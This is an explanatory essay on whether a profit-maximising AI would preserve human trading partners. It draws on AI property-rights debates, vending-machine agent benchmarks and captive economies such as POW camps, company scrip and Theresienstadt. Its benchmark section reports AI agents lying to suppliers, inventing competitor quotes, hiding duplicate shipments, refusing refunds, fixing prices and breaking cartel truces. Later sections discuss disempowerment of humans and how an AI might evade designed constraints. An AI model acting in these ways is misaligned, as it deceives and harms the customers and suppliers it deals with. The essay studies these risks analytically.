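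Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and go to court, as corporations can. If trade raised each side's payoff from peace to 5, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But each would still attack if it expected the other to, so peace would depend on expectations, as the value of money does. A money-maximiser that needed people would already have a lot to gain from peace. People might have less to gain, and could still decide to shut it down.

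### Would AIs keep the law for their own sake?

In the arguments so far, the AI keeps people only because it needs something from them. Some writers think that AIs would leave people's property alone even if people had nothing to offer, because AIs would rely on the same laws to protect their own. If these writers are right, people could be safe even after AIs no longer needed to trade with them.

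The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009, in *Prefer law to values* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He compared people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need locals who will respect their property. He thought that if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a long time.

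Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why AIs might not take people's property. The property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next. Even those whose property was safe would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

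The second reason applies directly to an AI that wants purchasing power. Suppose it could replace people with AI suppliers, but the seizure of human property would alarm those suppliers so much that they stopped building factories. The AI's money would then buy less, so λ would be lower than it had seemed.

Assadi's main historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private property between 1918 and 1921. He said on episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (February 2026) that industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone, whereas AIs might take it only from humans.

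Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that AIs could exclude people from property rights if people produced nothing. He argued that these rights are useful because they encourage productive agents to work and invest, so AIs could keep them for everyone who was productive. An AI that was still productive would have no reason to think it would be excluded next.

Assadi replied that it would, because newer AIs would eventually make it obsolete too. By then it might own a great deal, and it wouldn't want to have helped set a precedent for robbing those who are no longer useful. The most advanced AIs might never become obsolete, but they would still employ weaker ones, which might strike or demand higher wages if they felt threatened. Filan suggested that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might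 destroy the computers first.

This argument is serious if there are many kinds of AI and each expects to be overtaken. It gets weaker if AIs can upgrade themselves instead of becoming obsolete, or if progress eventually stops. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan thinks that would be harder, because designers can build AIs to be easy to modify, and nobody designed the human brain.

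Historical examples give some support to both of them. Assadi points out that Amazon doesn't rob people who sell ice cream on the beach, though it is far better organised than they are. But he also discusses the Cherokee. The United States government took their land and sent them to Oklahoma despite its treaties with them. He argues that this harmed the United States, because other tribes found it harder to trust American offers. Still, white Americans went on buying, selling and inheriting land under the same legal system, evidently because they didn't expect to be next. So a property system can survive the complete exclusion of one group if everyone else can tell who is excluded.

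Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes so powerful that it can ignore how everyone else would react. It could also fail if AIs became so good at coordinating that they didn't need property rights, or if they agreed on rights for AIs only. He thinks that giving AIs property rights early, while they still work alongside people, would make an AI-only agreement less likely.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, takes a similar view and compares people to pensioners. American workers pay taxes that support retired strangers because paying is easier than becoming outlaws or emigrating. But pensioners can vote, and many workers expect to become pensioners, whereas no AI expects to become human. A commenter on Patel's essay adds that groups that lose all their economic power seldom keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy.

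Even if AIs obeyed the law perfectly, property rights would protect only what people still owned. A money-maximising AI could buy people's land, houses and shares at the market price, and once they had spent the money, the same law would protect the AI's property from them.

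## Do today's profit-seeking AI agents protect the markets they depend on?

Nobody has built a money-maximiser, but several developers have told language models to make as much money as they can and recorded how the models treated the people and programs they traded with. The models often lied to suppliers, ignored customers who deserved refunds and fixed prices with rivals. These results are weak evidence against the self-limiting argument, because in nearly all of the experiments the agent had no way to destroy its market and little to lose by harming it.

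### A year with a vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how well AI agents run businesses. In their first simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents built on language models each managed a vending machine. Each step was simple, but the agents often got worse at the job as a run went on.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The agent is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, and that unrealised profits won't count.

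In the terms used earlier, this is a goal of nominal money with a deadline. Unsold stock and customer goodwill are worthless to the agent after the last day. Suppose a $3 refund keeps a customer who brings in $1 of profit a month and would otherwise leave. The refund is worth paying early in the year but not in the last two months.

The simulation may have given agents even less reason than that to protect their market. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that determine sales, but not how the agent treated earlier customers. If that treatment has no effect, refusing every refund can't hurt the agent's market, so an agent that does this isn't neglecting it.

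OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' published solo results with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. Researchers have since built similar tests with online shops and a supermarket, including StoreBench and RetailBench. According to *AutoVend* (2026), itself a test of vending agents, such benchmarks mainly measure how much money the business ends up with. An agent that cheats its way to a high balance therefore scores well, and people discover the cheating only if they read its messages.

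### What happened to the suppliers and customers?

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and Grok 4.7. Each model had six solo runs, and then the three competed in four games of Vending-Bench Arena, where every agent has its own vending machine at the same location and its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the results and compares them with those of earlier models.

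| Model | Average balance after a solo year | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes from other suppliers, ignored refund requests, and proposed or joined price cartels in every arena game |
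| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 for a soda and asked to pay $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes not to tell suppliers when they had sent the same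 order twice.

Some models also treated customers badly. Across six arena games in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one game Opus 5 reasoned, perhaps correctly, that ignoring customers' emails would save money because it saw no clear penalty.

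GPT-5.6 Sol did well while treating customers decently, and so had GPT-5.5 before it. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and made more in the arena than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded none of them. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score in the table and the cleanest record with suppliers. The models differ in too many other ways for these results to show that honesty increases profit, but the results do show that an agent can come first without lying or refusing refunds.

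In a real market, lies like these could do lasting harm if suppliers stopped believing anyone's quotes and had to check each one. A simulation with one or three buyers and a fixed last day is poorly suited to detecting that kind of harm.

### Cartels and broken truces

Price-fixing is more interesting for the self-limiting argument because it requires patience. A seller in a cartel gives up the quick gain from undercutting the others in return for higher prices later.

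In one arena game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. Once its two rivals agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified, though Sol had broken the agreement first. Inc. Russia, which reported the episode, adds that management accepted complaints throughout the games but never acted on them.

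The sums explain why Sol cheated. Suppose 90 people a day buy a bottle and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. A seller who alone drops to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60, a gain of $38.10 that day. Whether cheating is worth it depends on how the others respond. If they match the new price and stop there, each seller makes $19.20 a day, so the cheat loses only 30 cents a day. If the sellers keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $1.50, nobody makes a profit and the cheat's gain is wiped out in two days.

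Over the six games, Opus 5 broke eleven such truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 one.

Claude models have formed cartels since at least February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 got its rivals to raise the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to a cartel, and threatened a price war against any seller who left it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to them, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten if the two models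 were equally likely to form cartels.

The tendency isn't a fixed feature of capable models. Three months after Fable 5, none of the three models in the September round colluded.

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices against each other in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices and sales but couldn't talk to each other. They settled on prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. GPT-4 is an old model by now, so the result matters mainly because it shows that agents don't need to be very capable to keep prices high.

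A stable cartel should not count as protection for the market, because the sellers hold back from competing with each other and their customers pay higher prices as a result. A cartel does stop raising prices when further increases would lose it too many sales, much as Olson's stationary bandit stops raising taxes, but by then customers may be much worse off than before.

In some cases, an agent wanted a rival to survive, but on terms the rival would not have chosen. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, and described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Opus 5 offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. This is the closest behaviour in the arena to what the self-limiting argument predicts, because the agent has a use for its trading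 partner and therefore a reason to keep it in business.

### Why did some agents hold back?

Agents sometimes wrote down why they refused to join a cartel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, reasoned that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8's reasons usually seemed to concern the consequences for itself. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it rejecting one scheme as "risky and probably against the rules". In another game, the model coordinated prices after noticing that the rules had no penalty for doing so.

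The self-limiting argument requires only that the AI expect to have less money without its customers. Andon Labs' published excerpts contain plenty of reasoning about prices, penalties and rivals, but no agent in them holds back because its customers might run out of money or stop trusting vending machines.

That may be because a single vending machine in San Francisco has no effect on whether San Franciscans can afford soda next year. A human owner wouldn't worry about it either. An AI that ran a large part of the economy would have to worry about whether its customers could still afford what it sold.

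It is also hard to infer motives from these runs because the models often identify their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that idea influenced its conduct, the conduct is weak evidence about how it would treat real people. According to Inc. Russia, Petersson's response is that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet established that the models can.

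### Shops with real customers

Agents have also run real shops, though so far they have mostly been too bad at it to threaten anyone but their owners.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

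This was generous to the customers, but it hardly looks like care for long-term trade, because a shop that sells below cost soon closes. Project Vend looks more like the work of an assistant that has trouble saying no. A later experiment at *The Wall Street Journal* had a similar result. An agent with $1,000 and a second agent as its chief executive ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

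By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven AI-run vending machines in offices, and these had taken more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card, two human employees and a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease. The rent is $7,500 a month, so the cash alone would cover it for about thirteen months. Luna is closer to a real business than anything in the arena, because a customer it treats badly can tell the neighbours and its employees' wages depend on its decisions. But the founders monitor every interaction, and say they opened the shop to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold.

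Andon Labs now also lets models invent businesses and compete for real profits. In early December 2026, its *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed fifteen of these businesses, including a same-day printing service for funeral programmes. All fifteen were losing money, with combined losses of about $2,700. They depended on human customers as completely as the self-limiting argument supposes, but had made only twelve sales between them.

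### Five fishers and one lake

A vending agent can't use up its customers, but other experiments give agents a resource they can exhaust. The best-known is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one of its scenarios, five language-model agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining stock doubles before the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, but collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

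If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again a month later. Each agent can do this for eleven months and take 20 tons in the twelfth, for a total of 130 tons. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and their total stays at 20 tons each.

Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested ruined the resource their agents shared, which was a fishing lake, a pasture or a river depending on the scenario. Even the best model sustained it for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers traced many of the failures to agents that couldn't work out how their catch would affect the group later. When the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everybody fished as they did, the lake lasted much longer.

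In GovSim, the group gains most by limiting its catch, so emptying the lake is a mistake, whereas it can be the profitable choice for Clark's whaler to drive whales extinct. GovSim is therefore evidence about whether an AI would *foresee* the loss of its trading partners, as the self-limiting argument assumes. The models of 2024 often failed to predict that overfishing would empty the lake, which is much simpler, but we can't infer from this how the far more capable models of late 2026 would do.

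Better reasoning might not be enough to protect a resource that several agents use, because each still gains by taking more than its share. In the 2025 study *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a public goods game, where each player can pay into a common fund or benefit from what others pay in. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated much less than some ordinary models. The same problem would arise if several money-maximisers depended on one human economy, but not if there were a single one with no rivals.

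### Would the goal last long enough to matter?

The self-limiting argument also assumes that the AI keeps wanting money until its plans are complete. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested something like this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents a goal to pursue while trading in a simulated stock market, then put them under pressure to pursue a different one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted somewhat from their original goals, and they drifted more as they became more likely to copy patterns in their own earlier behaviour.

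A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 takes between 60 and 100 million tokens, hundreds of times as many. The best agents now work steadily to the end, which agents in early 2025 often couldn't do. But if an agent's goal comes from its instructions and can weaken under pressure, its greed or restraint is weak evidence of how an AI that refused to let its goal change would behave.

### A test that somebody could run

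These results favour neither side on whether a money-maximiser would preserve its trading partners. They do count against the more modest hope that an agent that depends on trade will treat the people it trades with fairly. Some agents did, but others cheated wherever cheating seemed to carry no penalty.

A better test would let the agent make a quick profit by destroying its market. Suppose its customers bring in $300 of profit a month, and it can make $2,000 once by selling them spoiled food, after which they all leave for good. An agent that wanted the highest final balance would keep its customers if the test had a year left, because they would bring in $3,600, but would sell the spoiled food if it had six months left, because they would bring in only $1,800.

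Experimenters could move the deadline or hide it. An agent that refused to sell the food even in the last week would have some reason other than money. An agent that sold it in the first week would have either failed to predict the loss or disregarded it, and its written reasoning might help show which. Experimenters could also add a second group of customers, made up of programs that would keep buying whatever happened to the people. If the agent protected its human customers only until the programs arrived, that would be direct evidence against the weakest premise of the self-limiting argument.

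## How little of a human economy would be enough?

If the AI keeps a human economy going because its money would otherwise be worthless, it still has to decide how many people to keep, what they can own, and whether they can refuse to deal with it. None of this is part of its goal, so it would choose whichever arrangement gave it the best score with the fewest resources. Some of those arrangements would be far from what most people would call a society.

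### Five economies, from open to empty

In an open market, people own most things, choose their work, start businesses that compete with the AI and vote on the laws it trades under. A managed population of customers still chooses what to buy, but the AI decides how many customers there are, what they earn and what they hear about. In a captive economy, people can't leave or refuse the power that runs it, though they may still trade with each other. A token market has only a handful of people, whose job is to keep setting a price, like the two survivors who sell each other paperclips. In the emptiest economy, a ledger records sales that nobody made.

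| Economy | Goals it satisfies | What it costs the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open market | All of them, though the AI's share of all wealth stays low | Land, energy and goods for billions of people, who might compete with it or switch it off |
| Managed customers | All of them | Nearly as many goods, and the effort of managing people, but less risk |
| Captive economy | All of them | Guards, and the output it loses because people have little reason to work |
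| Token market | Currency units, mark-to-market wealth and share of wealth; purchasing power if the AI gives the few people goods to sell; profit if somebody else supplies their money | Upkeep for a few people, and whatever it gives them |
| Records only | Currency units, mark-to-market wealth at recorded prices, and share of wealth | Computer storage |

An AI that maximised the number of currency units could skip to the arrangement in the bottom row and keep only as much of the Federal Reserve as its definition of a dollar required.

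Even an AI that maximises purchasing power, which looked like the most hopeful goal for people, would need very few of them. Such an AI does best when others own half of everything, but those others could be just two people. Suppose a town has 100 sacks of flour, of which the AI owns 50 and a thousand townspeople own the rest. If the AI moved the townspeople's 50 sacks to two of them who would sell readily and never haggle, its money could still buy 50 sacks. Its robots could produce the flour, so it wouldn't need the other 998 people for their labour either. Keeping two rich captives would also be much cheaper than keeping a town.

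Designers could prevent this by counting only goods that people make themselves. The AI would then have a reason to keep many workers and to leave them part of what they produced, as a stationary bandit does, but it would have no reason to free them. Captives have used money before, though how well it worked varied a good deal.

### Cigarettes in the camps

British prisoners of war in Germany had a busy market in camps they had no right to leave. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes it, drawing on Radford's own time as a prisoner in camps of 1,200 to 2,500 people. Prisoners paid two cigarettes for a cup of coffee or to have a garment washed, 30 for a pastel portrait and about 80 for a shirt. Each bungalow had a notice board where people advertised what they wanted and what they offered.

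The cigarettes that the prisoners used as money came mostly from the Red Cross, which normally sent 25 or 50 per man per week. Sometimes several hundred thousand arrived within a fortnight and prices soared, then fell again as the prisoners smoked them. An ounce of pipe tobacco traded for 25 cigarettes but made 30 hand-rolled ones, so some prisoners rolled their own. Eventually machine-made cigarettes almost vanished from trade, and buyers and sellers had to check the thickness of each cigarette.

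In the summer of 1944 the camp's shop and restaurant issued a paper currency, the Bully Mark, fully backed by food in stock. At first one Bully Mark was worth one cigarette. In August the Red Cross supplies halved, and people no longer wanted to trade good food for paper that they could spend only on snacks and tea. The Bully Mark fell to four-fifths of a cigarette, then further, and soon nobody outside the restaurant would take it. Holders eventually got full value for their notes in cups of coffee or prunes.

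So captives can refuse a currency, even one backed by goods and supported by the senior officer. An AI that ran a captive economy could not be sure that people would value its money just because it promised to exchange it for something. It might have to offer things they wanted, or ban the alternatives.

The camp differs from an AI's captive economy in two ways. First, the Germans who controlled the prisoners had no fortune in cigarettes and mostly left the market alone, whereas a money-maximiser would have a large stake in the currency. Second, the camp's goods came from outside. Radford compares the Red Cross to "Nature" in an economics textbook, because food arrived without anybody in the camp producing it. If one AI controlled the whole world, no goods could come from outside.

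### Tokens for the company store

Coal companies in West Virginia issued their own money, called scrip. According to The West Virginia Encyclopedia, miners could spend scrip at face value in the company store, but the company would not exchange it for cash. Independent shops often accepted it at 10% to 30% below face value, and traders who bought it for cash took at least 25% off. A miner who sold $10 of scrip for cash therefore lost at least $2.50, which was roughly what he paid to be able to spend his wages elsewhere.

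The company controlled the supply of scrip, but scrip was also the company's own debt, and it deducted what it had issued from the miner's wages on payday. Employers elsewhere did the same on a large scale. *Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent‐seeking state in Britain* (Tan, 2011) estimates that as late as the third quarter of the nineteenth century, the value of British coal firms' scrip was at least 9% to 24% of that of English country or Scottish banknotes.

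Some mine owners also had political control. In Gary, West Virginia, the coal company's general superintendent acted as unelected mayor and could evict residents (Singh, 2023, *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns*). In Logan County, mine owners paid the sheriff to have union sympathisers assaulted.

But the miners were less trapped than this suggests. Fishback (1986) found that competition from other shops and mines held down company-store prices, and that miners generally weren't in debt to the store or paid entirely in scrip. The Encyclopedia describes pay envelopes marked with a wavy line, meaning no wages were due, and reports that some men had to work off the cost of their journey to the mine. Both accounts can be true, because a miner who had drawn all his pay in advance was due no wages but owed the store nothing. Fishback adds that conditions varied with how badly the mines needed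 workers. Singh reports research by the economist William Boal, who found that miners moved fairly quickly to mines that paid more. The railways that carried the coal out also carried passengers.

An AI that owned nearly everything would have no rival employers. Its aim would also differ from that of a coal company, which wanted coal and issued scrip as a cheap way to pay for it. A money-maximiser that paid people in its own tokens would gain nothing by collecting them again, if its accounts subtracted outstanding tokens as debts. It would need goods in exchange, or customers whose money came from somebody else.

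### A bank that existed to be visited

The ghetto and camp at Theresienstadt, in German-occupied Czechoslovakia, had a bank, savings books and its own banknotes. The Nazis took deportees' real money on arrival. Shlain writes in *The German Reasons for Establishing a Bank in Ghetto Theresienstadt* that the bank opened to make the ghetto look like an ordinary town. It deducted about half of each worker's wage for living expenses, put a quarter into a savings account that the worker couldn't draw on, and paid the last quarter in cash. Sixty officials kept more than 50,000 accounts up to date. They sent the balance to the Germans once a month, and an auditor occasionally came from Berlin to check that the notes were circulating correctly.

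The notes bought very little. Shlain lists poor-quality goods taken from new arrivals, a dark drink that the café called coffee or tea, tickets to cultural events, and the use of communal showers. In Centropa's *Jiri Munk's 'savings Book' From Terezin*, a survivor remembers a shop that displayed mustard substitutes but had nothing for sale. According to a museum text on Google Arts & Culture, it is unclear whether the notes could buy anything. Spurlock Museum's *Theresienstadt Currency* reports that some researchers think they had no real function, while some survivors recall shopping with them. Perhaps the notes could be used only at certain times or by certain people.

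The Germans controlled the supply of notes, which the National Bank in Prague printed. Every official tour began at the bank, where the director had to give a speech the Germans dictated. Prisoners carried their savings books at all times in case a visitor asked about their savings. Meanwhile, the Germans were deporting many of the account holders to death camps.

The people who ran Theresienstadt used its crowns to deceive visitors and, as the Sydney Jewish Museum points out about ghetto currencies generally, to take the inmates' cash and goods. They didn't care what the crowns were worth. A money-maximiser that wanted purchasing power would gain nothing from such notes, because they bought almost nothing.

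The case is more relevant to designers who try to define a "real" economy by its outward signs. Theresienstadt had wages, savings, a circulating currency, regular statistics and an outside audit. An AI scored on a list like that could pass every check while the people in its economy lived in terror and had almost nothing to buy.

### Growth that leaves people behind

People can also lose their place in an economy without being coerced. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes one way this could happen. In Jedlička's summary, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI systems first replace people's labour and then their part in economic decisions. AI-generated content comes to drive culture, and states run by AI systems no longer depend on their citizens. Nobody has to plan any of this. Institutions gradually stop serving people, and by the time they have, the change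 is practically impossible to undo.

The resulting hollowed-out economy would suit a money-maximising AI well. There would be more output for it to buy, and other firms could replace human customers. The AI wouldn't have to spend anything to make people poor.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the economic part is unconvincing. It agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own the capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AIs do earn wages, developers can make more AIs until competition drives wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left at more than 50%. On this view, it is more likely that a few people will own nearly everything.

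One reply is that firms whose owners insist on approving decisions will lose to firms that let AI decide. The notes answer that an owner can leave an AI entirely unsupervised and still collect the profits, but this works only if the AI hands them over. The notes make an exception for sabotage by misaligned AI, and a money-maximiser managing someone's investments would have an incentive to keep the returns. So their objection is good against the general theory, but it gives little reassurance about an AI that maximises money.

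Jedlička objects instead that in these scenarios every feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people organise, strike and vote, and they act on what they expect to happen. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money, and an AI's currency could fail in the same way. Such reactions could restrain an AI as long as people could still vote and had goods to withhold, but they would also give the AI a reason to keep people from noticing what was happening.

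Growth figures alone wouldn't show what has happened to people in the economy. That takes both the share of output they use and the amount. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people use 70 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and people use 60. Output has grown tenfold, but people's share of it has fallen from 70% to 6% and they are poorer. If they used 200 of the 1,000 units, their share would still have fallen, to 20%, but they would have almost three times as much as before.

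The most familiar measure is labour's share of income. US workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, while corporate profits reached a record 13.2% (Hindustan Times, *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*). A narrower official measure for nonfarm businesses fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

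These numbers don't show that the American economy is hollowing out in Kulveit's sense. Economists also blame globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of very large firms for the decline, which started decades ago. Most profits still belong to people, and the economist Ray Perryman, in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), points out that workers own shares through their retirement accounts. He adds that some of what workers don't get goes to taxes and to replacing worn-out equipment.

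Three measures would be better. The first is the share of all income that reaches people in any form, including dividends and state benefits. The second is the share of output that people consume, rather than output used to build more machines. The third is the share of assets that people can sell or redirect without an AI's consent, which matters because income can exist only on paper, as the blocked savings at Theresienstadt did.

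### Why a good life is rarely the cheapest answer

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues that designers could rarely avoid all this just by mentioning humans in the goal. Its example is an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could arrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. If only humans counted, it could breed or clone the most symmetrical ones. It would keep them in whatever conditions used the fewest resources, and probably wouldn't let them move around freely.

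Egg farming is a similar case. Hens are safe from extinction because farmers have no cheaper source of eggs, but people who cared mainly about the number of eggs put hens in tiny cages and bred them to lay faster. Where hens live better, it is usually because somebody with some power cares about them.

Suppose a designer tells an AI to maximise the number of humans who accept its money. Supporting a free person takes 10 units of resources a year, and supporting a captive raised to accept the money takes 2. With 1,000 units a year, the AI can support 100 free people or 500 captives, so captives give it five times the score. The more weight the AI gives to human acceptance, the stronger this incentive is.

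The argument is about what is cheapest, so it can fail where people's freedom earns more than it costs, just as a stationary bandit gains by limiting what he takes. Unlike a caged hen, which still lays eggs, a frightened and badly informed engineer may not do good work. That could protect people whose work the AI needed and couldn't get any other way, but it wouldn't do much for anybody else.

### Would informative prices need free people?

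A better reply starts from the argument, long made by economists following Friedrich Hayek, that no central body can gather all the local and half-conscious knowledge that prices summarise. *Anarchist Automation* (2026), a proposal for an economy that relies much less on markets, calls this the most theoretically serious objection to its plans.

A price can carry such knowledge only if people can say no. When shoppers are free to walk away, sales of bread at 5 tokens show that some people would rather have a loaf than anything else they could get for 5 tokens. The sales wouldn't show this if the AI had ordered everyone to buy a loaf. So a designer might tell the AI to maximise the value of its money *at prices that carry information about what people want*. Q Home's demand for an active market was a step in this direction. The AI would then need people who could make real choices, which perhaps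 means free people, because forged records and obedient captives wouldn't produce such prices.

Radford's camp supports half of this argument. The authorities there tried to fix prices by crossing out any advertisement that differed from the official scale by more than 5%. This worked while supplies were steady. After supplies were cut in August 1944, the relative prices of foods changed and the scale didn't keep up, so the authorities' control made official prices useless as information. Trade moved to a black market, and the authorities eventually gave up.

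The camp is evidence against the other half of the argument, because its free prices were very informative even though the traders were prisoners. In hot weather cocoa got cheaper and soap got more expensive. The price of dried fruit rose permanently after someone discovered how to make strong drink from raisins and sugar. One morning in March 1945, a rumour spread that parcels were coming. Radford, who had failed to sell a treacle ration for three cigarettes, sold it for four within ten minutes. By ten o'clock the men knew the rumour was false, and nobody would buy treacle even for two. The men couldn't go home, but they could refuse any particular trade, and this was enough to make prices informative.

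Prices also reflect what people want given the choices they have, however bad those are. In the last winter of the war, hungry smokers in the camp traded food for very few cigarettes. Those prices were accurate, but they did not show that the camp was in good order.

### Could a designer write the freedom in?

If prices can be informative without people being free, the designers would have to specify freedom as a separate goal. They might begin by rewarding information, which they can measure in bits. Someone choosing between two goods reveals one bit if they were equally likely to want either, and someone choosing among eight equally likely goods reveals three. An AI with this goal could therefore raise its score by making people's tastes more erratic, without making people any freer.

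The designers could count only information that the AI didn't already have. But an AI that could predict everyone's choices would then score close to zero, however free people were. It would score higher by staying ignorant or by making people harder to predict.

The designers could instead count only trades that people can refuse without becoming worse off. Whether a trade counts then depends on what people have when the AI makes the offer. Suppose a woman has ten loaves a week. The AI cuts this to two, then offers her two more for a week's work. She can refuse and still have her two loaves, so the trade counts, and she will probably accept it. To prevent this, the designers have to fix a starting point that the AI can't lower, for example by giving each person land and energy that it may never take or buy.

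The history of scrip suggests a third approach, requiring that people have somewhere else to go. Miners gave up a quarter or more of their scrip's face value to get money they could spend elsewhere, so the discount roughly measured how confined they were. An AI's score could fall whenever people would accept such a discount to exchange its money for another kind. The AI might respond by making its money more useful. It might also eliminate other kinds of money, since no discount can appear without them. At Theresienstadt, for example, the Germans severely punished anyone who took the ghetto's notes outside.

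So the goal would also have to require other markets that people can reach and that the AI doesn't control. This requirement comes closest to real freedom and is probably the best of the three. But an AI would also have the most reason to evade it, by secretly taking over the rival markets and keeping their names. As with the oil bank and its vouchers, somebody would have to find out who controlled what.

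A designer who managed all this would have written a goal that mentioned human beings, property the AI can't touch, a right to refuse and independent places to trade. The same conditions would protect people about as well if they were attached to a goal of making paperclips.
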